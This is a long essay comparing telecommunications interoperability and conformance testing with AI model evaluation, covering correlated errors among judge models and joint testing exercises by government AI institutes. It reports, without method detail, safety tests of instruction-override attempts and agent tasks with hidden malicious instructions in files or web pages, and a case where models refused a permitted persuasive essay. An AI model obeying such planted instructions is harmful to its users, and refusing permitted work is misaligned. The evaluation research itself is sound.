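The public probably most wants to know whether a model is harmless, and no list of test purposes can establish that. For example, the right answer to a question about the lethal dose of a medicine depends on whether a nurse or a poisoner is asking. OpenAI accepts that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends heavily on context and value judgements, and doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters. Testing against written clauses could even make the documents worse. Chan warns that developers under pressure to show compliance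 might make difficult clauses vaguer or leave them out.

But telecommunications engineers have never had complete coverage either. One test specification from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a separate clause for untestable test purposes. Chan similarly proposes that an AI developer report a result for each behaviour in its document or explain why it has none. Outside evaluators can do the same without first agreeing on what harmlessness is. They can declare which languages, tools and kinds of user they tested, write a purpose for each case, and list what they left out. If two institutes then get different results on the question about medicine, they can find out whether they disagree about the right answer or described the person asking differently. OpenAI reports that its staff often agreed once they had written down the competing considerations precisely.

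This makes results easier to compare, but a model that passes 200 such tests may still do harm in a case that nobody wrote down. A telephone maker also cannot pass by declaring that its product does very little, because a standards committee decides which functions are mandatory. An AI developer, however, writes its own behaviour document and can delete a clause that its model keeps failing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit these documents to the EU's AI Office. In Chan's reading, though, developers probably have to document compliance only for behaviours connected with systemic risks, and a model's failure to follow the law is not on the code's list of such risks. Until an outside body sets a minimum, evaluators will have to write some mandatory test purposes themselves and apply them whatever the developer has declared.

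## Testing when no product can serve as the reference

A tester can learn from a written requirement what should happen, but also needs something trustworthy to connect the product to. With an established technology, that is a mature test tool or a product that has worked for years. With a new one, nobody has tried the specification in practice, the test tool's developers had only that specification to work from, and every product is a first attempt. If two such products fail to exchange a message, the fault may be in either product, in the tool or in the specification.

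### How the first products qualify each other

ETSI's 2010 guide defines "qualified equipment" as a product that has passed rigorous tests with products from other suppliers. A tester normally connects each new product to one or more pieces of qualified equipment. When a new scheme starts and no qualified equipment exists, the tester connects two or more untested products to each other instead. If they work together, they all become qualified equipment at once, and none takes precedence. This equal status prevents the company that finished first from blaming the newcomer for every later disagreement.

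Later products join the pool by passing the full set of tests with equipment already in it. A new product doesn't have to work with every member, though each extra partner strengthens the result, as at a connectathon. If a company changes the design or code of a qualified product, the product loses its status and must pass again. This rule is stricter than IHE's supportive testing, but it makes sense because testers use the qualified product to judge others, so a fault in an update would distort other companies' results.

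The method's weakness is that it is circular. If the first products all contain the same mistake, they qualify together, and a correct newcomer fails against the whole pool. Its maker can get in only by copying the mistake or persuading everyone else to fix theirs. ETSI's advice to test conformance first guards against this danger. ETSI's *Automated Interoperability Testing; Methodology and Framework* (2010) describes an event where products worked together in 90 percent of the tests but followed the standard in only 60 percent, so in at least 30 percent they worked together while breaking the standard.

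A conformance test adds another reading of the text, which is useful if the test tool's developer arrived at it independently. Some circularity remains, because the developer may have misread the same sentence as the product makers.

### Four products and six pairs

Suppose four companies each build one of the first products for a new appointment-booking standard, and all six pairs of products run the same test. The engineers can use the pattern of failures to decide where to look first.

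| Pairs that fail | Most likely cause | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, A–D | A fault in A | Only A is right, and the others share a misreading |
| A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D | An ambiguous specification, which A and B read one way and C and D another | One reading is wrong, and two companies made the same mistake |
| A–B only | A fault in A or B that C and D tolerate | A and B chose options that do not fit together |
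| All six | A gap in the specification, or a broken test | A separate fault in each product |
| None | All four products are correct | All four share the same error |

Dates are a simple example. If the standard requires the day before the month and only A puts the month first, A fails with all three partners. If the standard does not give an order, A and B may put the day first while C and D put the month first. Each company then succeeds with one partner and fails with two, and the standard needs a new sentence specifying the order.

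A single failed pair is harder to interpret. Perhaps A writes "5" where the standard requires "05", and B rejects the date but C and D accept it. A and B have each failed one test out of three, so counting failures does not reveal that A is at fault. The engineers have to check the message against the text of the standard.

If all four companies put the month first when the standard clearly requires the day, every test passes. Comparing the products cannot reveal an error that they all share, however many pairs the engineers test. How confident the engineers can be after six passes therefore depends on how the companies arrived at their readings. If each company has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a sentence and they work independently, the chance that all four misread it is one in 10,000. If they all copied the same sample code, the chance is one in ten.

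### Three browsers with one database

Products from different companies are not always independent, as Web SQL shows. It was a proposal to let web pages store data on a user's computer and search it with SQL, a common database language. Versions of Safari, Chrome and Opera supported it, which would normally be good evidence that engineers could build from the specification. But all three used the same free database program, SQLite, so they agreed mostly because they shared that program.

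*Web SQL Database* (2010), a specification from W3C, the main standards body for the web, required browsers to support the same dialect of SQL as version 3.6.19 of SQLite. It stated in its list of references that the precise dialect "has not yet been specified", so an engineer who wanted to write a different database would have had to find out by experiment what SQLite did, bugs included. W3C stopped work on the document in November 2010 because it needed several independent implementations and everyone interested had used SQLite.

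Web SQL drew other objections. In a comment on Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010), Arun Ranganathan wrote that "do what SQLite does" was not a good standard, and that changes between versions of SQLite could make the web unstable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also found Web SQL inelegant and preferred a rival proposal called IndexedDB. So Web SQL lacked a second implementation partly because a company that could have written one did not want to.

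Some web developers thought the decision absurd. On a W3C mailing list, Maynard (2011) asked whether Web SQL had really died because SQLite was too good, and called that a catastrophic failure of the process. Gregor rejected a comparison with copying Internet Explorer 6, since SQLite is in the public domain and runs on every major operating system. This is a reasonable point, because anyone can read and use SQLite's code, but that code keeps changing. According to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*, Google had to keep updating SQLite to fix security problems, while the specification required browsers to behave exactly like version 3.6.19. Google eventually removed Web SQL from Chrome.

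The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, similarly gives a specification its highest rank, Internet Standard, only when at least two independent implementations work together and are in wide use. If two teams share only the document and their products still work together, the document probably contains what an engineer needs.

### When a popular fault becomes the standard

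Even independent products can drift from their specification together. Internet engineers long followed the advice to be strict about what they send and tolerant about what they accept. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains why this advice helps a young network but damages an old one. When a popular product sends something slightly wrong, other makers accept it because their customers want a working connection. The first maker then has little reason to fix the fault, and anyone who builds a new product has to allow for it too.

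Their example concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A browser's opening message can carry optional parts, called extensions, in any order, and some may be empty. Some servers broke off the connection if the last extension was empty. These servers were so common that makers of browsers and similar programs had to put a non-empty extension last. The standard contained no such rule, but a new product that ignored it would fail with those servers and appear to be at fault.

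Thomson and Schinazi conclude that new products are in effect tested against the products already in use, whatever the official document requires. Mistakes in the earliest products do the most harm because all later products have to work with them, which is also a reason to be strict with the first members of ETSI's pool. Thomson and Schinazi recommend that products stop with a clear error message when they receive something wrong, so that the maker of the faulty product finds out quickly. This works only if enough products are strict that a new product will encounter one, and if makers can update what they have already sold.

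Sometimes the document should change instead. BGP, which networks use to tell each other where to send traffic, originally required a router to reset the connection after an invalid update. Many networks used a milder response, such as dropping only the affected route, and the IETF eventually wrote precise rules based on that practice. Some engineers doubted that Thomson and Schinazi's advice applied in every situation, so the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF committee that published it, approved it broadly but not unanimously.

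### The references that AI evaluators use

AI evaluators can compare a model with several things, but none has earned the status of qualified equipment. A human baseline depends on whom the evaluators recruited, how long those people had and which tools they could use. A standard agent setup, meaning a fixed set of tools, instructions and limits, may work better for the model it was developed with than for others.

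Reference answers may rest on a narrow majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 language questions, each answered by 100 people and chosen to include both easy and contested ones. Only 179 of the questions had an answer that at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on.

Scoring software can be wrong too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models, at first using a program that took the first letter it found in a reply as the answer. The program misread answers from models that wrote long replies. Replacing it changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points and the average model's by 5.

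A judge model has a more systematic fault. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) scored models by whether their answers matched the judge's own. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models weaker than itself. It also marked down stronger models when they were right and it was wrong. A developer who trains a model to satisfy such a judge will teach the model the judge's mistakes, much as browser makers had to accommodate the faulty servers.

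Evaluators could still borrow ETSI's method and treat no single reference as authoritative. For example, they could grade the same 200 replies using an expert panel, an answer key and two judge models, then compare the four sets of verdicts in pairs. If one judge model differs from the other three, the evaluators should inspect that judge. If the two judges agree with each other but not with the experts and the key, either the question is ambiguous or the judges share an error. A judge that qualified in this way would need to qualify again whenever its provider updated it, which providers may do without notice.

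### How often language models share their mistakes

Cross-checks of this kind help only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. As with the three browsers, choosing products with different names does not guarantee that they will. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, but also when both were accurate, even if they came from different companies. Models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

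Kohli calculated how much a panel of judges loses in this way. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority on 9.1 percent of the questions. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have done so. Some of these answers may be defensible, since people also disagreed about many of the questions. But even on the 179 questions where people mostly agreed, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent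 to between four and six independent ones on such questions.

More capable judges still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each chose the better of two replies 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By Kohli's formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

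Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between these leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strong judges alone. The small models added independence but also many errors, because they were right only about two-thirds of the time on a task where guessing would be right half the time. On a second set of replies, about safety, the mixed panel was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the three strong judges.

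Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that explains this trade-off. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is:

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Two accurate judges with similar errors can jointly accept fewer false claims than two less accurate judges whose errors are less correlated. If each judge accepts 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2 percent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3 percent, while halving each judge's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 2 percent.

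The correlations in that example come from a study in which Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the internal activity of each of 15 open-weight models, whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers labeled true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

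### Looking for errors that every model shares

Pairwise comparisons also give a poor idea of how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions. In one case, the first model misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4. In another case, the third model misses 2 and 3 instead. In both cases, every pair of models has exactly one missed question in common, but all three models miss the same question only in the first case.

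Chen proves that this holds generally and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or about 5 percent, compared with about 2 percent estimated from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small count, the size of the gap is uncertain. A question that every model gets wrong may also have a faulty answer key, which an evaluator should check first. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons why GPT and Claude models confidently gave some of the same wrong answers in an exploratory sample of 46 questions.

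A consistency check can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. For the models' written answers, it found between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors, after correction for a tendency to answer "yes". An evaluator could run the check on judge models before trusting their agreement, although passing it would not rule out shared errors.

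Shared errors could also affect the harnesses. Programmers now often have language models write their code, so three institutes could easily end up with three harnesses written by similar models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs by different models often had the same underlying fault even when they failed different tests. In one task, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different ways, but most had the same fault. They relied on overall figures, such as the size of a grid, and ignored where the values lay. Institutes that want independent harnesses should therefore ask which people or models wrote the code, and have at least one team work from the written task description alone.

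### Two models need not agree

The main limit on using the pair method for AI models is that two language models can answer a question differently and both answers may be acceptable, whereas a failed record exchange between two hospital systems means something needs fixing. Disagreement between models can still reveal problems in the document that describes how they should behave.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve models requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Three judge models then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges found that all five models broke the spec on 1.1 percent of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1 percent of requests where the five disagreed strongly.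 Some of these cases came from contradictions in the spec. For example, under one principle models should assume that users mean well, and under another they should withhold risky information, so a model could break the spec by answering or by refusing. This resembles the split between A and B on one side and C and D on the other, with the fault in the specification.

But in 17.9 percent of the requests that caused strong disagreement, all five models passed. In one case, a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to build a gun, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative. The judges accepted every reply. The replies that suggested alternatives are more helpful, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the document should distinguish them from the others. Until it does, an evaluator cannot call the difference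 a fault.

The opposite can also happen. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider a breach of the document's rule that models should present any point of view on request. Whether or not they are right, comparing the models would not have flagged a problem, because all five refused.

Evaluators have more reason to expect judges to agree on a single recorded reply, because the reply and the document are both fixed. Yet any two of the three judges agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time. One found fault with 48 percent of the replies, and the other two with about 36 percent each. After reading examples, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to different readings of the Model Spec. For example, one judge faulted a reply about bank lending for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while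 another accepted it as an educational example. A clearer sentence in the Model Spec could settle that dispute, but replacing either judge would not.

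## Several institutes testing the same AI model

The closest counterpart to a plugtest in AI evaluation is a series of joint exercises run by government AI institutes. In these exercises, several institutes test the same model, whereas a plugtest brings together many products. If the institutes' scores differ, they have to look for the cause in each other's methods.

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

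### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and met weekly to compare their work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

One of those two was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how each harness picked the final answer out of a reply and how long a reply could be. If a harness cuts the model off mid-calculation, it finds no answer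 and marks the question wrong.

After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent. The model's apparent error rate fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, so the test set-up caused more than 60 percent of the mistakes that Singapore first counted against the model.

The other easy benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, to test whether the model invents one. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this benchmark. The scores are F1 scores, which are higher when a reply contains more of the correct answer and less of anything else.

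| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

The SQuAD scores differ by up to 9.4 points, and the difference wasn't caused by a bug. The US team had spent more time on its prompt. It added detailed instructions and also asked for written reasoning, so the results don't show which of the two helped more. The institutes responded by reporting how the score varied across prompting strategies. They also discussed registering their methods before the next exercise, so that they could find such differences before anyone had a reason to defend a particular score.

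### Differences between institutes and within them

Measurement scientists have a better model for this situation than the plugtest. To compare laboratories, an organiser sends each one a portion of the same water sample, and each measures the lead in it several times. A laboratory's own measurements vary a little, and its instruments or methods may also make all its results too high or too low. If these two sources of variation are independent, they add up:

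total variance = variance between laboratories + variance within laboratories

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which describes how far results typically lie from their average. Repeating its own test lets a laboratory measure only the variance among its own results.

The three original GSM8K scores average 93.7. Singapore's was 3.8 points below that, the UK's 1.1 above and the US's 2.7 above, which gives a sample variance of about 11.5 and a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Correcting Singapore's set-up reduced the variance by more than 90 percent, to 0.76, and the standard deviation to 0.9 points.

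These figures still include some variation within institutes, since each score might have been slightly different on another run. If each institute's score had a standard deviation of half a point from run to run, for example, subtracting that variance (0.25) would leave a standard deviation between institutes of about 3.3 points before debugging and 0.7 after. Three institutes are also too few for a precise estimate. Under the usual statistical assumptions, an observed standard deviation of 0.9 is compatible with a true one from about 0.5 to 5.5 points.

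The variation within one institute can be much larger when the model works as an agent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same set-up on LiveMCPBench, which has 95 tasks for agents that use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Part of this variation came from the scoring, because a judge model used newly generated criteria in each run. Two institutes with identical harnesses that each ran this test once would typically get scores about 7.6 points apart (5.4 × √2). If each averaged ten runs, the typical gap would be about 2.4 points. If an institute investigates every five-point gap between single runs, many of the gaps it investigates will therefore be due to chance.

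Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, and evaluators can reduce this variation, but not eliminate it, by setting the temperature to zero. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) gives rounding as one cause of the remaining variation. A computer that processes several requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are, and the tiny difference in the result can change a word. Judge models vary too, and one in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) changed its verdict on 16.2 percent of repeated items at temperature zero.

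Institutes can share an error, as products and judge models can, so similar results are not necessarily accurate. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they might have agreed on about 90 percent, and nobody would have had a reason to read the transcripts. Debugging can also create false agreement if institutes examine only the outlying score and stop once it matches the others. They should inspect a sample of transcripts from every institute, including those whose scores agree.

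### One institute runs the tests in ten languages

The exercise published in February 2025 tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Each model answered up to 699 prompts in each language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override the model's instructions. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and native speakers checked its judgments.

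Human evaluators judged 85.1 percent of one model's replies acceptable on average, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English. Both models were weakest against attempts to override their instructions.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan each repeated one language on their own systems. This made the languages easier to compare, but the exercise could show little about how results vary between institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", because its institute checked the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. In measurement science terms, Kenya was a second reader of Singapore's results rather than a second laboratory.

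The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the UK ran. The institutes agreed on all its prompts beforehand, which made the review faster than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### When the judge model and people disagree

The judge model and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5 percent of replies in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, and Telugu, at 15 percent. The most common disagreement was over replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful information anyway, which the judge model accepted because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained how and suggested getting legal advice. The judge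 model accepted the reply, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

An overall rate of disagreement can hide how poorly a judge finds the rare replies that matter. Japan's institute published the full counts for 400 replies from each model to one set of prompts.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, replies that the judge also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
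| Replies that only the judge found unacceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement on all 400 replies | 10% | 4.75% |

The judge disagreed with people less often about the second model, but it accepted 63 percent of that model's unacceptable replies, compared with 49 percent of the first model's. Disagreement was low mainly because the second model gave few unacceptable replies.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On Japan's counts, the judge's kappa was 0.62 for the first model. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reported a similar average of 0.64 and concluded that GPT-4o's verdicts aligned well with people's. The two results are not strictly comparable, because *IndicSafe* used four categories. A judge with a kappa above 0.6 can still accept half of the unacceptable replies, so evaluators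 should also report how many of them the judge missed.

The human verdicts were not a perfect reference either. Japan's institute said its reviewers could see the judge's verdict while making their own, which may have made them agree with it more often. A Korean reviewer changed their verdict after rereading a reply. French and English reviewers reached different verdicts on similar instructions for getting round copyright protection. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because the copyright there had expired. In such cases, two institutes can apply the same rule correctly and still reach different verdicts.

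### Agents, fraud and leaked data

The third exercise tested agents, and the institutes published a summary in July 2025. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers two sets of tests. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent could leak information by mistake. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money or messages.

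The larger agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. Both rates were much lower than in the languages exercise, although the models and tasks differed. A pass also required some competence, because an agent that did not complete an innocent task failed the test. The smaller agent handled innocent requests containing a malicious instruction better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the agent was worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

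Two judge models assessed the agents this time, and the organisers kept their verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet. *International joint testing exercise*, the summary from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the judges disagreed with people in about 23 and 28 percent of cases on average. One reason was that an agent's record contains many steps. If an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people usually failed it for the part it had done, while some judges passed it because the task was unfinished. Some of the increase in disagreement since the languages exercise may also be due to the reviewers' greater independence.

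Institutes can get different figures from the same run. The larger agent's pass rate in English is 57 percent in Canada's chapter but about 60 percent in France's and Korea's. One judge's disagreement rate on leaks in Mandarin is 65 percent in Australia's chapter, while the highest overall rate for any language in the main text is 41 percent. Some chapters' rates include disagreements about the type of failure as well as about pass or fail, which may explain part of that gap. If the institutes had agreed on a formula for each published rate and printed the raw counts beside it, the rates would have been easy to check.

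### Which settings changed the cybersecurity scores

UK AISI led the cybersecurity tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The institutes tested two open-weight models, called E and F, on 40 tasks from a hard benchmark called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called Intercode. They first agreed on a standard set-up with ten attempts at each task. Each institute then changed different settings to see which affected the score.

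The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one comparison using the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5 percent of Intercode tasks but only 10.5 percent of Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5 percent and 8.2 percent respectively. Changing the prompt had no significant effect overall, and neither did removing one of the tools, partly because the agents found ways to work without it.

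Raising the temperature lowered Model E's score but had little effect on Model F's. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest temperatures, while it tried more than twice as many different actions. Model F had other settings that limited unusual word choices, which may be why its score changed little. The report's detailed analysis and statistical model both point to Model E as the one that got worse, but its list of key findings names Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats this. In a separate test, Korea varied the temperature of the larger agent from the fraud tests and found no significant effect, so evaluators can't assume that different models will respond to temperature in the same way.

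Repeated attempts were useful because they showed inconsistency that a single attempt would have missed. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57 percent of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so for 49 percent. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. More attempts reduce only the variation between runs, so an institute that wants to know how a model would do on other tasks of the same kind needs to use more tasks.

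Doubling the token budget, which limits how much text an agent can process and produce, barely raised Model E's score on Cybench. The model had used up its original 2.5 million tokens on about 81 percent of its failed attempts, but it had mostly been repeating itself. The institutes warned that stronger models might make better use of a larger budget, so evaluators need to find, for each new model, the point where extra tokens stop helping.

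The analysis estimated the effects of temperature, tokens, tools and prompts, but the best-fitting statistical model had no term for the institute that ran the test. The exercise therefore provides good evidence on the effects of settings but almost none on how much results vary between institutes. The best evidence on that variation is still the pilot, in which all three institutes reported scores on GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0.

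### Faults in the test machines

The institutes also searched the Intercode logs for signs that the practice computer had malfunctioned, such as timeouts and missing files. Such signs appeared in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. On one task, which both models failed all ten times, the agent could not download a file it needed, although a person could open it in an ordinary web browser. On another, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

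A keyword search is a rough method because an agent can cause a timeout itself by running a slow program. The large difference between the models suggests that the search counted some of the models' own mistakes. If every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, Model F's Intercode score would rise from about 57 to about 74 percent and Model E's from about 68 to about 72 percent, putting Model F ahead. The true effect is probably much smaller, since the institutes thought most of these tasks could still be solved another way.

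The institutes suggest that evaluators consider excluding tasks on which agents repeatedly run into such faults and fail. But this can distort the score, as dropping broken runs does, so it is safer to repair the machine and rerun the task for both models.

### The network's guidance for outside evaluators

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned this experience into advice for third-party evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers capability tests that use existing benchmarks and automatic scoring. It doesn't cover agents, safeguard tests or tests of how a model tends to behave, which are left to other documents.

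The network asks evaluators to state why they are running a test and exactly what it should measure. It then asks them to divide the questions into separate sets: a handful for initial trials, roughly 70 to 80 percent for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score only. Without this split, they may tune a prompt to the same questions they use for the final score. If the benchmark is large enough, the tuning set can be a smaller share.

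Much of the other advice would have helped in the earlier exercises. Evaluators should begin with small runs, read transcripts, run each question several times and report the uncertainty. They should label each version of the test, keep full logs, and record the model version, the settings and the company that hosted the model, since two providers can serve the same model with different limits. If they use a judge model, they should compare a representative sample of its verdicts with human verdicts. The network also describes pre-registration, in which reviewers approve the experiments and a draft of the report before testing starts, as best practice.

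To make results comparable, the network says evaluators should always score replies in the same way, but whether they use the same prompt depends on their purpose. On SQuAD, the American score is the better estimate of what Llama could do with careful prompting, while the British score shows what it did with basic instructions. If a report stated the purpose of each test, readers could choose the score they needed.

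The network also advises evaluators to catch badly configured models by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is useful, but like debugging only the outlier, it gives no warning to an evaluator whose score happens to match a mistaken published one.

The guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton researchers argued in their comment, *NIST benchmark reliability*, that testing accuracy alone is not enough and that reliability should be an explicit objective. A companion report, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), describes statistical models that divide the variation in scores into its sources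 and estimate how hard each question is. Adding a term for the institute to these models could provide the estimate missing from the cybersecurity tests.

### What a standing programme would need

The three exercises used different models, tasks and divisions of labour, so they don't show whether the institutes are getting better at reaching the same result. Laboratories check this through regular rounds of testing under a fixed protocol.

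For AI, the protocol could have two parts. In the first, every institute would use its own harness but the same questions, prompts, scoring rule and number of runs, so any difference beyond chance would point to a fault. In the second, each institute would try to get the best performance from the model in its own way, within the same limits on time and computing. In the pilot, the GSM8K comparison was close to the first part and the SQuAD comparison to the second. Open-weight models would suit the early rounds because every institute can keep an identical copy.

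The programme would also need reference models whose correct score the organisers know and the institutes don't. The simplest would be a program that returns prepared replies in place of a model, with exactly 700 in 1,000 correct. Some replies could be very long, and others could give the answer in an unusual format. An institute that reported 640 would know that its harness was wrong, even if every other institute had also reported 640. Such a program would test the harness and scoring, but not an institute's skill at prompting a real model. Organisers could also send the same real model twice under different names to show how much each institute's results vary by chance.

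More institutes would also help. If all ten members took part and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the plausible range for the true standard deviation would shrink from 0.5–5.5 points to about 0.6–1.6. Regular rounds would then show whether the same institute's scores were always high or low. The members would first have to agree on what to report. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members support report templates but have not settled how flexible these should be. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says they planned to work next on best practice for agents. Agents' results already vary widely within one institute.

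NIST has started a permanent programme with some of these features. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme tests models in a closed environment on data that their developers have not seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It begins with models that analyse images. Entry is voluntary, and NIST plans to add models and tasks in four phases (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). But NIST is the only tester, so the programme compares models and not evaluators. Another institute would have to run the same tests with its own harness to check NIST's scores.

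## Finding the errors in the tests themselves

Two institutes with flawless harnesses can still agree on a wrong score if the tasks they share contain mistakes. A faulty phone test fails good phones or passes bad ones, so telecommunications engineers check their tests before anyone relies on them.

### How ETSI checks a test before release

A conformance test is a program, so it can have bugs. Van der Veer and Wiles describe ETSI's most rigorous check of its tests, which it used for 3G phones among other products. Engineers run every test on more than one test platform, usually in a commercial laboratory or at a company that makes test tools. They also run it against products from several suppliers. They keep a full record of the results and release a test only after it has passed this check.

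Comparing results across platforms and across suppliers reveals different faults. If the same phone passes on one platform and fails on the other, the cause is in a platform or in an instruction that the platforms implement differently. If every supplier's phone fails on both platforms, the engineers should suspect the test or the standard before the phones. Neither comparison shows whether a test would catch a faulty phone. To check that, someone has to run the test on a phone known to be faulty.

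Full validation can add as much as 40 percent to the cost of a test specification, and ETSI does as much of it as its budget and the supply of finished products allow. For mobile phones, an outside industry group that certifies handsets, the Global Certification Forum (GCF), requires it. The GCF has to make sure that each test case runs on a range of commercially available test equipment. A phone should then get the same verdict in its maker's laboratory as in an independent one.

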